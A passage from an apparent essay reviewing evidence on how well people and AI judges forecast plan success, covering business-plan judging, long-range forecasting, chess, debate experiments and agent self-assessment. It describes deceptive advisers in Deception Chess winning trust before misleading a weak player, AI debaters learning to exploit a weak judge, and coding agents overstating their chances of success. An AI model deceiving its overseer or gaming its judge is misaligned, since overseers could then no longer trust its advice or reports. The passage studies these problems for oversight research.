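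Choosing projects by their estimated cost can produce overruns even if every planner is honest and unbiased, an effect called the optimizer's curse. Suppose ten proposed railways would each cost $1 billion, and the estimates are right on average, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 20 per cent. If the government builds the line with the lowest estimate, that estimate will average about $690 million, and the finished line will cost about 45 per cent more, which is as large as Flyvbjerg's average overrun for rail. Real governments don't choose on estimated cost alone, so selection may explain much less than this. Its effect is hard to measure because nobody finds out what the rejected projects would have cost.

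### Business plans in Nigeria

YouWiN!, a business plan competition in Nigeria, avoids part of this problem because researchers followed the losers as well as the winners. *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard* (McKenzie and Sansone, 2019) compares the judges' scores with what had happened to the firms three years later. The competition drew 23,844 applications in 2011. The organisers offered training to the best 6,000 applicants, received 4,517 full plans and gave 1,200 winners an average of almost $50,000 each. They picked 720 of those winners at random from the semi-finalists.

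The judges had good conditions for this kind of work. All 20 were experts who knew the local business environment and had practised on sample plans. The plans averaged 13,000 words plus financial projections, and the judges typically spent 30 to 45 minutes on each, scoring it without seeing the applicant's name. The organisers told them to look for the firms most likely to succeed.

Three years later, 93.6 per cent of the winners were running a business, compared with 58.4 per cent of the non-winners, whose outcomes therefore left more to predict. McKenzie and Sansone fitted each method below to four-fifths of the non-winning firms and tested it on the rest.

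| Method | Firms whose survival it predicted correctly |
| --- | --- |
| Same prediction for every firm | 58.8% |
| Judges' scores | no better than 58.8% |
| Two models using a few traits chosen by economists | 63.9% and 67.1% |
| Three machine-learning methods with up to 566 variables | 60.2% to 66.2% |
| A short test of abstract reasoning | 67.1% |

The judges did no better at predicting jobs or profits among these firms. Among the winners, firms with higher scores did employ more people, but the scores explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in employment. The link was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for the size of each grant. The statistical models were weak too, with none explaining as much as 4 per cent of the variation in the winners' profits. An investor who backed the tenth of firms that the judges scored highest would have found 13 to 16 per cent of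 the most successful firms, compared with 10 per cent by picking at random and typically about 20 per cent by using the models.

McKenzie and Sansone could compare only firms that had passed the first round, and judges may be better at spotting hopeless applicants than at ranking promising ones. However, some of the remaining plans scored as low as 3 out of 100, and even low scores did not predict failure. The reasoning test is flawed as an alternative to judging because applicants took it after the competition, and the researchers assumed that the applicants' ability had not changed. McKenzie and Sansone also mention a smaller study in Ghana in which judges' evaluations had some predictive power.

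One part of the judges' scoring predicted outcomes better than the total score did. Among the non-winners, the mark for the owner's ability to manage predicted survival, jobs, sales and profits. This fits the success of the reasoning test, since both concern the person who will carry out the plan. But the mark predicted none of these outcomes among the winners, so it is worth studying further but is not yet dependable.

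### Forecasts 5 to 25 years ahead

Three years is short for a railway or a research programme. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had found that experts' political forecasts became less accurate as the horizon lengthened from one year to five. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts that 13 people had made in 1988 and 34 in 1997 about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders, including secessions.

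The table reports discrimination and Brier scores. A discrimination score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that events that happened always got higher probabilities than events that didn't. The discrimination figures come from *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), a commentary by the same researchers. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better.

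| Forecasts | Discrimination, 5 years | Discrimination, 25 years | Brier score, 25 years | Brier score from the base rate, 25 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear weapons, experts | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear weapons, others | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders, experts and others alike | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The last column shows the score a forecaster would get by giving every case the same probability, equal to how often the event actually happened. This is reference-class forecasting with hindsight, since nobody in 1997 knew how often borders would change by 2022. The nuclear experts still had only half the error of this method, so detailed knowledge can improve a good deal on a base rate even at 25 years. For borders, the forecasters' advantage over the base rate shrank from about a third at five years to about an eighth at 25, and expertise made no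 difference.

How fast forecasting skill fades therefore depends on the subject. Treisman, who commented on the study, suggested that experts forecast well over long periods when the causes are regular. A country needs certain technology and motives to build a bomb, whereas borders change for many different local reasons. By this reasoning, a judge should trust forecasts about familiar kinds of engineering over a longer period than forecasts about how customers or rivals will react.

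Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that their samples were small, that the forecasters had about a minute per country, and that the researchers had chosen slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a chance of being right. Most countries stayed as they were, while a plan normally succeeds only by changing something.

The forecasters also tended to underestimate how risk accumulates over time. A 10 per cent risk in each five-year period comes to 41 per cent over 25 years, because $1 - 0.9^5 = 0.41$. Most people who gave at least 10 per cent for the first five years raised their later forecasts by less than this calculation requires. They made the same mistake as the players who underestimated the chance of drawing at least one red marble in seven tries.

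### Feedback that comes too late

Judges of long plans get few chances to learn from such mistakes. Suppose someone gives every project a 90 per cent chance of success when the true figure is 70 per cent. After ten projects, there is a 15 per cent chance that they have seen at most one failure, which would give them no reason to doubt their forecasts. If they approve one five-year project each year, the tenth result arrives 14 years after the first approval.

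Even when the outcome is known, it may be hard to tell whether the forecast was good. Tetlock and colleagues note that nobody can know whether the yearly risk of nuclear war between 1997 and 2022 was 5 per cent or almost nothing. At 5 per cent a year, there would still be a 28 per cent chance of 25 years without a nuclear war. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy found that many older forecasts can't be scored at all because their wording was too vague or the necessary information is no longer available.

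People also seldom see what would have happened otherwise. McKenzie and Sansone mention that owners who had taken part in the Nigerian competition could not tell how much winning had mattered to their firms.

### Developers' forecasts about AI tools

Programmers can misjudge a tool even though they see results within hours. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (METR, 2025) studied 16 developers working on 246 tasks from their own projects. The developers estimated how long each task would take with and without AI, and METR then randomly decided whether they could use it for that task.

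The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24 per cent, and after the trial they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. Tasks actually took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). Doing the work barely changed their estimate, because each developer did a task only once and never saw how long it would have taken the other way. These forecasts were about a tool's effect on speed, not whether a plan would succeed.

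The slowdown applies to tools from the first half of 2025. Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers returning from the first trial took 18 per cent less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4 per cent less. Both confidence intervals include zero (38 per cent less to 9 per cent more for the returning developers, and 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more for the new ones).

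METR considers even these results unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of those surveyed held back tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. The tasks missing here are those on which developers expected AI to help most, so the true speed-up is probably larger, as METR also thinks. METR is changing the design of its study.

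In a later survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Looking back to March 2025, when the first trial was finding a slowdown, respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable. This estimate doesn't strictly conflict with the trial, which measured time rather than value. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, and METR suspects this is because they had in mind earlier gaps between perceived and measured gains.

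## Experiments with judges weaker than the planner

In chess and some AI benchmarks, a computer or a later result supplies the right answer, so researchers can measure how far a judge falls short and whether advice from a stronger player or AI system closes the gap. By contrast, nobody can rerun a railway project to find out what a better judge would have said beforehand.

### Chess moves checked against perfect play

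Computers have worked backwards from finished games to find the result of perfect play by both sides from every chess position with six or fewer pieces. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used tables of these results to grade 24.6 million moves by online amateurs and 880,000 by top tournament players. They counted a move as a blunder if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss.

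Their main measure of difficulty was $\beta$, the share of the available moves that are blunders. A simple formula roughly fits how often players went wrong:

$$\Pr(\text{blunder}) = \frac{\beta}{c - (c-1)\beta}$$

Here $c$ is how many times more likely a player is to choose any given sound move than any given blunder. It is about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the top players. If half the available moves are blunders, the formula gives a blunder rate of 6 per cent for amateurs and 1 per cent for top players. If nine in ten are blunders, the rates are 38 and 8 per cent. So a top player blunders slightly more often when nine in ten moves are blunders than an amateur does when half are.

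The researchers then tried to predict whether an amateur would blunder, using a sample in which half the moves were blunders.

| What the prediction used | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing (guessing) | 50% |
| Time left on the clock | 53% |
| Ratings of the two players | 55% |
| Difficulty of the position | 75% |
| All of these | 75% |

Among players facing exactly the same position, rating alone still predicted blunders with 62 per cent accuracy. But in a few common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. Players who spent longer on a move also blundered more, even in the same position, probably because they took longer when they didn't know what to do.

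If plans are like chess in this respect, the number of ways a plan can go wrong matters more than who approves it. An experienced programmer could be less reliable at judging the 20-step payment plan than a novice at judging a plan to rename some files. However, Anderson and colleagues knew what share of the possible moves were blunders only because a computer had solved the positions, and nobody has a comparable solution for a payment system.

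People can recognise to some extent the positions in which a player is likely to blunder. In an online quiz, 720 chess players saw pairs of positions, with the players' ratings and the time left, and guessed which one White had blundered in. They were right 69 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for the researchers' model. Many of the amateur games allowed each side only three minutes, so the finding about time is weak evidence about a user who has an afternoon to read a plan.

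### Good moves that experts do not expect

The solved positions come from the end of a game, when few pieces are left. Earlier in a game, the best available standard is a program that plays better than any person. The most famous example comes from the board game Go, where the program AlphaGo played a match in 2016 against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game surprised both Lee and the commentators. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes the move as exceptionally strong and treats it as an example of knowledge that the machine had and people lacked.

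An overseer who rated moves by how experts normally play would probably have given this one a low rating. But surprise is weaker evidence of misjudgement than a wrong forecast, because a judge can be surprised by a move and still approve of it after ten minutes' thought. A single move that became famous for being unusual also can't show how often experts misjudge good moves.

Schut and colleagues also describe a chess position that shows the difficulty more clearly. White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack the black king, and most players would capture a pawn and keep attacking. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, instead retreats the queen and starts moving its pieces to the other side of the board. This takes pressure off the black king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. A judge who looks just a few moves ahead would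 see only the lost pressure.

The researchers wanted to know whether people could learn such ideas. They searched AlphaZero's internal calculations for patterns that distinguished its chosen line of play from the lines it rejected. They kept the patterns that another AI system could learn from examples and that seemed to be missing from human games. Four top grandmasters then solved puzzles based on these patterns, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same patterns. The preprint, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, gives their scores:

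| Grandmaster | Before seeing AlphaZero's solutions | Afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, so people can learn some of what AlphaZero has learned. But the percentages are consistent with sets of only 12 or 16 puzzles, in which case the fourth player gained a single puzzle. Some of the improvement could also have come from practice, since all four players saw the solutions. The players did not learn one of the concepts at all. The researchers also counted a move as correct only if AlphaZero chose it, though another move may be just as good.

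Even after the teaching, three of these world-class players disagreed with AlphaZero on more than half the puzzles. This suggests that a user probably won't learn to understand a stronger planner by reading a few of its plans. But the grandmasters had to find the move themselves. The study didn't test whether they could recognise a good move once it was proposed, which should be easier.

### Advisers who may be lying

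In 2023 volunteers tried a test that Yudkowsky had suggested, which they called Deception Chess. A weak player faces an opponent who would normally win. Three stronger players discuss each move with the weak player by text, but two of them secretly want that player to lose. The game represents a situation in which a person takes advice from several AI systems without knowing which are honest. The organiser managed to hold only two games.

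| | First game | Second game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player's strength | rating of roughly 850 | new to chess |
| Advisers' strength | roughly 1,550 | roughly 1,900, on a more generous scale |
| Opponent | a program rated about 1,250 | a weaker program |
| Result | won | lost |

The first player won without working out which adviser was honest, and afterwards gave one of the two deceptive advisers a 70 per cent chance of being the honest one. Both deceptive advisers had mostly suggested good moves in the first half of the game to earn trust. One of them also stopped the player from making a mistake the honest adviser had recommended, by claiming that the recommendation was a plot. The player also benefited when the opponent gave away a pawn.

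In the second game, a deceptive adviser recommended taking a rook with a knight, while the honest adviser insisted that this was a terrible blunder. With time running out, the player took the rook, despite being sure that the adviser recommending it was lying, and lost the queen in return. The player had not realised that there were two liars, and had earlier misread chess notation and made moves that nobody had suggested. Since the player couldn't follow more than a move or two ahead, the advisers had to argue from general principles, which the liars could do just as well as the honest adviser.

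The organiser thought the confusion about notation made the second game a worse test. One reader disagreed, arguing that people who get help from AI systems will be confused too, and that good advisers should anticipate this.

One win in two games is compatible with any win rate from about 1 to 99 per cent. The two games also differed in the player, the advisers and the opponent, so we can't tell whether the larger gap in skill caused the loss. The win is mildly encouraging, because at these ratings the first player would be expected to score only about 0.09 points per game without advice. But nobody measured how the same player did without advice, or with honest advice only. Distinguishing a 70 per cent win rate from a 50 per cent one would take about 90 games under each condition, and each of these games lasted more than two hours.

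A reader suggested testing single positions instead, which is faster and stops the player from learning whom to trust by seeing how earlier advice worked out. *AI debate*, an online exercise inspired by these games, did this with two positions. A chess player wrote the arguments for both an honest and a deceptive adviser. Three readers answered for the first position, and all chose the deceptive adviser's move, although the two moves were close in strength. One of them at first favoured the honest adviser's move, but grew suspicious because the analysis supporting it was too long to check.

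In the second position, one reader questioned both advisers at length, put the chance that the deceptive one was honest at 75 per cent, and chose the move it recommended, which turned a clear advantage into a clear disadvantage. With a chess engine's help afterwards, the reader could play six moves further and still not see why the position was lost. Obfuscated arguments cause the same difficulty in debates between AI systems.

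### Debates with more judges

Larger experiments on debate have mostly used factual questions. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. The judge in consultancy is like a user who hears about a plan only from the agent that wrote it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which AI judges agreed more often with stronger advisers, and so became less accurate as the advisers improved.

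In the early experiments, results depended on whether the debaters had information that the judge lacked. According to the review in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), debate beat consultancy in 2023 when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. A 2024 study found that when the debaters and the judge had the same information, judges did not consistently do better with a debate than by answering directly. A user who approves a coding agent's plan may be in either position. The agent may have read files that the user hasn't opened, or it may reason better about code that both have seen.

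*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also compared debate with double consultancy, in which the judge reads a case for each answer but neither adviser sees the other's. If judges do better with debate, the difference comes from the debaters' attempts to refute each other.

More recent studies with human judges favour debate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. After a debate, the correlation between their judgements and the truth was 0.41, compared with 0.20 after consultancy. Consultancy also tended to make people more confident whether or not they were right.

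Carro and colleagues had people judge claims about ten little-known developments in science and technology, after an exchange in which each AI debater had three turns of up to 100 words. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic.

| Human judges | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One adviser (consultancy) | 51% | 49% |
| Debate | 41% | 58% |
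| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 46% | 65% |

The gain from debate was statistically significant, but the judges who saw a debate started below 50 per cent, so random guessing would also have raised their score. Their percentages correspond to 38 of 92 people answering correctly before the debate and 53 after it. Guessing would produce 53 or more correct answers about 9 per cent of the time. The vote is stronger evidence for debate, and it suggests that part of the judges' error was random. Letting groups of judges discuss the debate afterwards brought no further improvement.

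The judges' confidence also helped predict whether they were right. Across this debate group and the people who later discussed a debate, 61 per cent of judgements were correct. Only 28 per cent of judgements were made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, but 75 per cent of those were correct. Christiano's strategy of rejecting work that is hard to check requires people to notice when they don't understand, which these judges could do only to some extent.

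AI judges benefited less from the debates. Without being told to hold particular beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 per cent accuracy, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72 to 48 per cent, no better than guessing. A developer who replaces human judges with a small model to save money could therefore get worse judgements from the same debates.

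None of these judges had to say whether a long plan would work, and the closest experiments concern mathematical reasoning. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which training AI debaters against a weaker AI judge made answers more accurate, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Researchers can detect this in mathematics because they know the correct answers, but with a plan that nobody has carried out, they would have to wait for the result.

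### Predicting which research idea will work

A research idea is a short plan with an uncertain result, and published papers contain thousands of results to check forecasts against. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) turned such papers into pairs of competing ideas, such as two ways of getting round a chatbot's safety training. The judge has to say which idea will do better on most of a set of benchmarks, which tests only discrimination.

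They fine-tuned the language model GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs with known results and gave it a tool that found and summarised earlier papers. For comparison, they recruited 25 researchers who worked in or read widely about the relevant area. Five of them judged each of 45 pairs, spending about nine minutes on a pair, and their majority vote was the group's answer.

| Judge | Correct on the 45 pairs |
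| --- | --- |
| Majority of five experts | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic | 60.0% |
| Fine-tuned model with paper search | 64.4% |

The experts as a group did no better than guessing. The best experts' score is inflated because the researchers chose them by their scores on these same pairs. Individual experts agreed with the majority 75 per cent of the time, so their errors may have had a common cause. In a further test, the experts often picked the worse idea when it had the more complicated mathematics.

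The model's lead over the majority was only seven pairs out of 45, so the size of that lead is uncertain. On the full set of 1,585 test pairs, the model was right 77 per cent of the time. It was right 63.6 per cent of the time on unpublished ideas that researchers had already carried out for another study, so it is unlikely to have simply seen the results. Its accuracy barely depended on whether the newer idea had won, so it was not just picking the newer method in each paper.

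Most of the improvement came from training on outcomes. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored 52 per cent with the same paper search, and the other leading models of the time also scored close to chance. A model trained on these experts' opinions instead would have learned little, at least about these 45 pairs. This matters for Christiano's dispute with Alfour because an AI supervisor that learns only to give answers people find accurate could make the same errors of judgement they do.

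*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that, after fine-tuning, even small models can match or beat leading ones at forecasting which research ideas will succeed. But it covers only research on language, and it did not measure how well such a model would shortlist new ideas. Picking the top-rated idea from thousands would also tend to select one the model had overrated, a problem known as the optimizer's curse.

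### AI agents' forecasts of their own success

If experts struggle to forecast results, a user might ask the agent how likely it is to succeed. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 programming tasks that typically require changes to several files. One copy of a model did the task, and another copy estimated the chance of success before, during or after the work. The second copy could read the code but not run it.

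In the table, a discrimination score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | Tasks completed | Average estimate after the work | Discrimination before | Discrimination after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

In these forecasts, the models were optimistic, like Ben, and almost as unable as Ann to tell good plans from bad ones. All three were slightly worse at this after seeing the finished code, although the differences could be due to chance. One model first gave a plan a 45 per cent chance of success because it could not confirm a setting's exact name. It raised this to 82 per cent after reading the code, which looked plausible but failed.

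Asking several models did not solve the problem either. All three models predicted the same outcome for 87 per cent of the tasks before the work started, but only 13 per cent of those predictions were right. Averaging their estimates would have left most of this error in place.

Kaddour and colleagues also told the models to look for bugs before giving an estimate, which resembles the AI assistance Leike proposed for finding flaws. All three models became less overconfident. Discrimination rose from 0.55 to 0.64 for Claude and from 0.51 to 0.57 for Gemini, though neither gain was statistically significant. GPT lowered its estimates about equally for successes and failures. Rescaling GPT's original estimates produced almost perfect calibration but, as with Ann's forecasts, that would not help a user decide which tasks to run.

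The agent's estimates usually fell as it worked, by about the same amount whether it went on to succeed or fail. A user who stopped the agent whenever its confidence dropped would therefore stop many runs that were going to succeed. These tasks took at most about 15 minutes, and newer models may forecast better. However, *Last Step Matters* (2026) found a similar problem in longer research tasks, in which agents search the web for an answer. It tested agents' stated confidence, the probabilities they gave to their own words, and the consistency of repeated answers. These signals were of limited use for predicting failure when measured partway through a task, and agents often abandoned one line of search for another.

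Training could improve these forecasts, as it did for research ideas. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) proposes that an agent's confidence at step $t$ should match the chance that the whole task succeeds, given everything that has happened so far:

$$c_t \approx \Pr(\text{success} \mid \text{history up to step } t)$$

Earlier work was about whether the current step was correct. On a long task, several steps may all lead to success, so the only clear measure is the final result. These results are slow to collect. An agent working on 15-minute tasks without a break would produce about 2,900 results in the time it takes to finish one month-long task. Developers would therefore have to train mostly on short tasks, then test whether the forecasts stay accurate on long ones.

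## AI-written plans rated before and after they are carried out

Training on results improved AI systems' forecasts, and results can also show how well people judge AI-written plans. In several 2025 studies, people rated such plans, which were then carried out.

### Choosing between two short plans

In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, 126 people used the Planorama interface to answer 300 questions, half maths and half trivia. For each question, a language model had written two plans of about three steps each. Two-thirds of the users first picked the plan they thought would help them answer more accurately and quickly. The interface then gave them one of the two plans at random, whatever they had picked, along with a calculator or a search engine and three minutes to answer. The study collected 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts.

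If users had simply followed the plan they picked, nobody would have found out how they would have done with the other one. But a user can't try both plans, because after the first attempt they may know the answer. Each plan therefore had different users, and one plan might have got the better ones by luck. The researchers corrected for this with item response theory, which exam designers use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of a question:

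$$\Pr(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma(\theta - \beta)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the user's skill, $\beta$ is the difficulty of the question when answered with that plan, and $\gamma$ is how sharply the result depends on skill. If $\gamma$ is 1, a strong user ($\theta = 1$) with a poor plan ($\beta = 0$) has a 73 per cent chance of answering correctly, and so does an average user ($\theta = 0$) with a good plan ($\beta = -1$). Judged by raw success rates, the two plans would look equally helpful. The researchers modelled the time taken for correct answers in a similar way, and called the plan with the lower difficulty more helpful.

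| How the plan was picked | More helpful plan picked, maths | More helpful plan picked, trivia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preference of most users | 52% | 56% |
| Preference of GPT-4o | 59% | 56% |
| Ratings from six reward models | 51–60% | 51–53% |
| Whichever plan worked better for a GPT-4o agent | 57% | 63% |

With 150 questions in each subject, someone guessing would usually score between 42 and 58 per cent, so the users' preferences were not clearly better than guessing. The preferences predicted speed alone somewhat better. In maths, the preferred plan was the faster one 61 per cent of the time.

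Noise in the measurements probably lowered all these scores. Only seven to nine people tried each plan on average. Suppose one plan works for 90 per cent of users and another for 75 per cent. If eight people try each, the better plan comes out ahead only about 78 per cent of the time, counting a tie as half a win. A judge who picked the truly better plan 70 per cent of the time would score 61 per cent. Judges also had little to predict when two plans were almost equally good.

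The study also compared users who happened to receive the plan they had picked with users who received the one they had rejected. The two groups were about equally fast and accurate. So users were not picking plans that were worse for others but better for themselves.

### Approving and editing an agent's plan

Approving a single plan also takes calibration. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people recruited online. An agent built on GPT-3.5, already an old model by then, planned and carried out six simulated errands, and three of its original plans were flawed. Depending on their group, people could edit the plan, check and correct each action as the agent worked, do both, or neither.

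For each task, people said whether they trusted the plan to produce the correct outcome. The researchers counted trust as calibrated when someone trusted a plan with the top expert rating or distrusted any other plan. The average calibration score was about 0.50 in all four groups. A person who trusted every original plan would also score 0.50, and most people came close to doing that. The figures below are for the 63 people who could change neither the plan nor the actions. The trust percentages are derived from the calibration scores.

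| Task | Original plan | People who trusted it | Runs with a correct result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exchange currency | flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Repay a credit card | flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set alarms | sound | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | sound | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | sound | 81% | 6% |

On average, 87 per cent of these people trusted a plan, but only 54 per cent of the runs gave a correct result. They trusted the flawed plans almost as often as the sound ones. The researchers also scored trust in the credit card plan as a mistake, although that plan usually worked, and trust in the Japan plan as correct, although that plan nearly always failed.

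Letting people edit the plans did not make their trust better calibrated. Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. Some repaired the currency plan, which raised its success rate from 0 to between 10 and 13 per cent. But others damaged sound plans. The alarm task succeeded about 92 per cent of the time when people left the plan alone and about 78 per cent of the time when they could edit it.

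Checking each action helped most with the trip to Japan, where the agent tended to choose an itinerary that conflicted with the request. Checking raised the success rate on that task from about 5 to 22 per cent. Over all six tasks, people who could both edit plans and check actions got 56 per cent right, compared with 54 per cent for those who could do neither, which is not a significant difference. Those who could do both also found the work more demanding and felt less confident.

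These people risked no money of their own and earned only five pence for each correct result, so they may have checked less carefully than a shop owner would. The fault in the currency plan was also hard to see. The plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step. A tutorial had explained this rule, but the plan would look sensible to anyone who forgot it. A modern agent would probably handle all six errands better, so trusting every plan would do less harm, even if people were no better at telling good plans from bad.

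### Research ideas before and after 100 hours of work

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, followed plans that took far longer to carry out. In an earlier study, experts had rated ideas for research on language models, some written by researchers and others by an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The new study had 43 researchers choose topics they knew, then gave each a random idea on one of those topics without saying who had written it. They each spent an average of about 100 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. Then 58 expert reviewers scored the papers and code, also without knowing who had written the ideas.

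| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Human ideas before | Human ideas after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The effectiveness score comes closest to measuring success, because it reflects whether the new method beats existing ones. On the form reviewers used after the ideas were carried out, a 6 meant noticeable improvements in some tests, a 5 meant mixed results and a 3 meant the method was mostly no better. The experts therefore expected the AI ideas to work reasonably well, but on average the results were worse than mixed.

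Before the ideas were carried out, AI ideas scored significantly higher than human ideas on all four measures. Afterwards they scored lower on all four, but with only 43 projects those differences could be due to chance. The stronger evidence is that AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than human ideas' scores on every measure. Stricter reviewing after the work would not explain this, because it should have lowered both groups' scores. The optimizer's curse probably doesn't explain it either, because the researchers assigned the ideas at random instead of picking the highest-rated ones.

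How well someone judges human plans may be a poor guide to how well they judge AI-written ones, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to use past results to correct a judge's forecasts. The experts' average forecast for human ideas was almost exactly right, so someone who checked only those forecasts would have seen no need to correct them. But their average forecast for the AI ideas was almost two points too high.

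The initial scores also poorly predicted which ideas would succeed. The correlation between effectiveness scores before and after the ideas were carried out was 0.17 for the AI ideas and 0.02 for the human ones. For the human ideas, the experts resembled Ann, the imaginary judge who gets the average right but cannot tell which plans are better. But there were so few ideas that the true correlations could be as high as about 0.5, and disagreement among reviewers would also bring the measured correlations closer to zero.

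Changes to the ideas explain little of the fall in ratings. The researchers could adjust the details of an experiment but not the method it tested, and they made about three kinds of change per idea in both groups. One AI idea relied on a dataset that did not exist. Six other AI ideas called for people to evaluate the results, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. Leaving out those six ideas did not change the conclusions.

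The effects of other differences between the groups are harder to rule out. People working on human ideas spent 113 hours on average, compared with 94 for AI ideas. The extra effort may have improved the results, or the AI ideas may have needed less work. Another 23 people started and did not finish, nearly all for personal reasons. All the ideas concerned ways of prompting language models, and the AI ideas came from a 2024 model, so the gap may be a different size for newer systems or other kinds of research. The final scores are also opinions, although the reviewers had seen real results.

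### Why weak plans looked good

Planorama's users preferred plans with fewer and shorter steps. They also preferred trivia plans that repeated words from the question and maths plans with repetitive wording, which may have looked more orderly. Together with readability, these features explained 12 to 14 per cent of the variation in users' preferences but at most 5 per cent of the variation in how helpful the plans were. The same features explained more of the variation in the preferences of GPT-4o and the reward models, at 37 per cent in maths and 58 per cent in trivia. Trivia plans with fewer steps did tend to help more, so brevity was sometimes a useful cue.

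The researchers also read all 129 pairs in which most users had preferred the less helpful plan. One pair was for a question about a basketball player who scored 345 points in 15 games, with four free throws and five two-point shots per game. The question asked how many three-pointers she averaged per game. Most users preferred the plan that used totals for all 15 games and divided at the end, perhaps because the method was more familiar. Only 30 per cent of people given that plan answered correctly, compared with 100 per cent of those given the other plan, which worked out the points per game first.

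Other faults appeared only when someone used the plan. One plan required finding director Andrew Stanton's "biggest box office hit", and the search engine sent five users to a page about *John Carter*, a flop. To foresee this, someone judging the plan would have had to know how the search engine would respond to that phrase. Someone judging the payment plan would similarly need to know how the new provider's system responds to each request.

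In the study of research ideas, the experts sometimes rated how valuable success would be instead of how likely it was. One reviewer wrote that an idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but admitted that this was hard to predict. Another was impressed by a plan to have native speakers judge the results, but the researcher later dropped that step. Once the ideas had been carried out, reviewers paid much more attention to missing comparisons, heavy computing requirements and whether the method worked.

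### Sound plans that fail in practice

A plan can also fail when its steps are correct. The Planorama researchers examined 100 failed attempts by users and a GPT-4o agent to carry out some of the least helpful plans. Most failed because the user or agent made a mistake on a correct step. One user, for example, had to multiply a price by the number of letters in "Jessica" and counted six letters instead of seven.

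He et al. found the same with their agent. In 717 cases, the agent started with a top-rated plan, and about a third of these still ended with a wrong result. Nearly all the failures happened because the agent filled in a wrong detail or failed to produce a valid action.

A plan's chance of success therefore depends on who carries it out, and someone who checks only that every step makes sense will overestimate that chance.

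For the same reason, testing a plan with one agent gives only a rough guide to how well it will work for someone else. The plan that worked better for Planorama's GPT-4o agent was often the worse one for people. The six reward models scored between 35 and 43 per cent at picking the plan that would help the agent more, where guessing would score about 50.

### Judging a finished record

Developers also use AI judges to compare records of what agents have already done. In these hindsight ratings, the judge can read the agent's commands and the resulting error messages instead of predicting them. But a record may contain hundreds of commands and outputs, so the judge has to find the few lines that matter. Even if it does, the record may end before a problem appears, such as a customer's payment failing.

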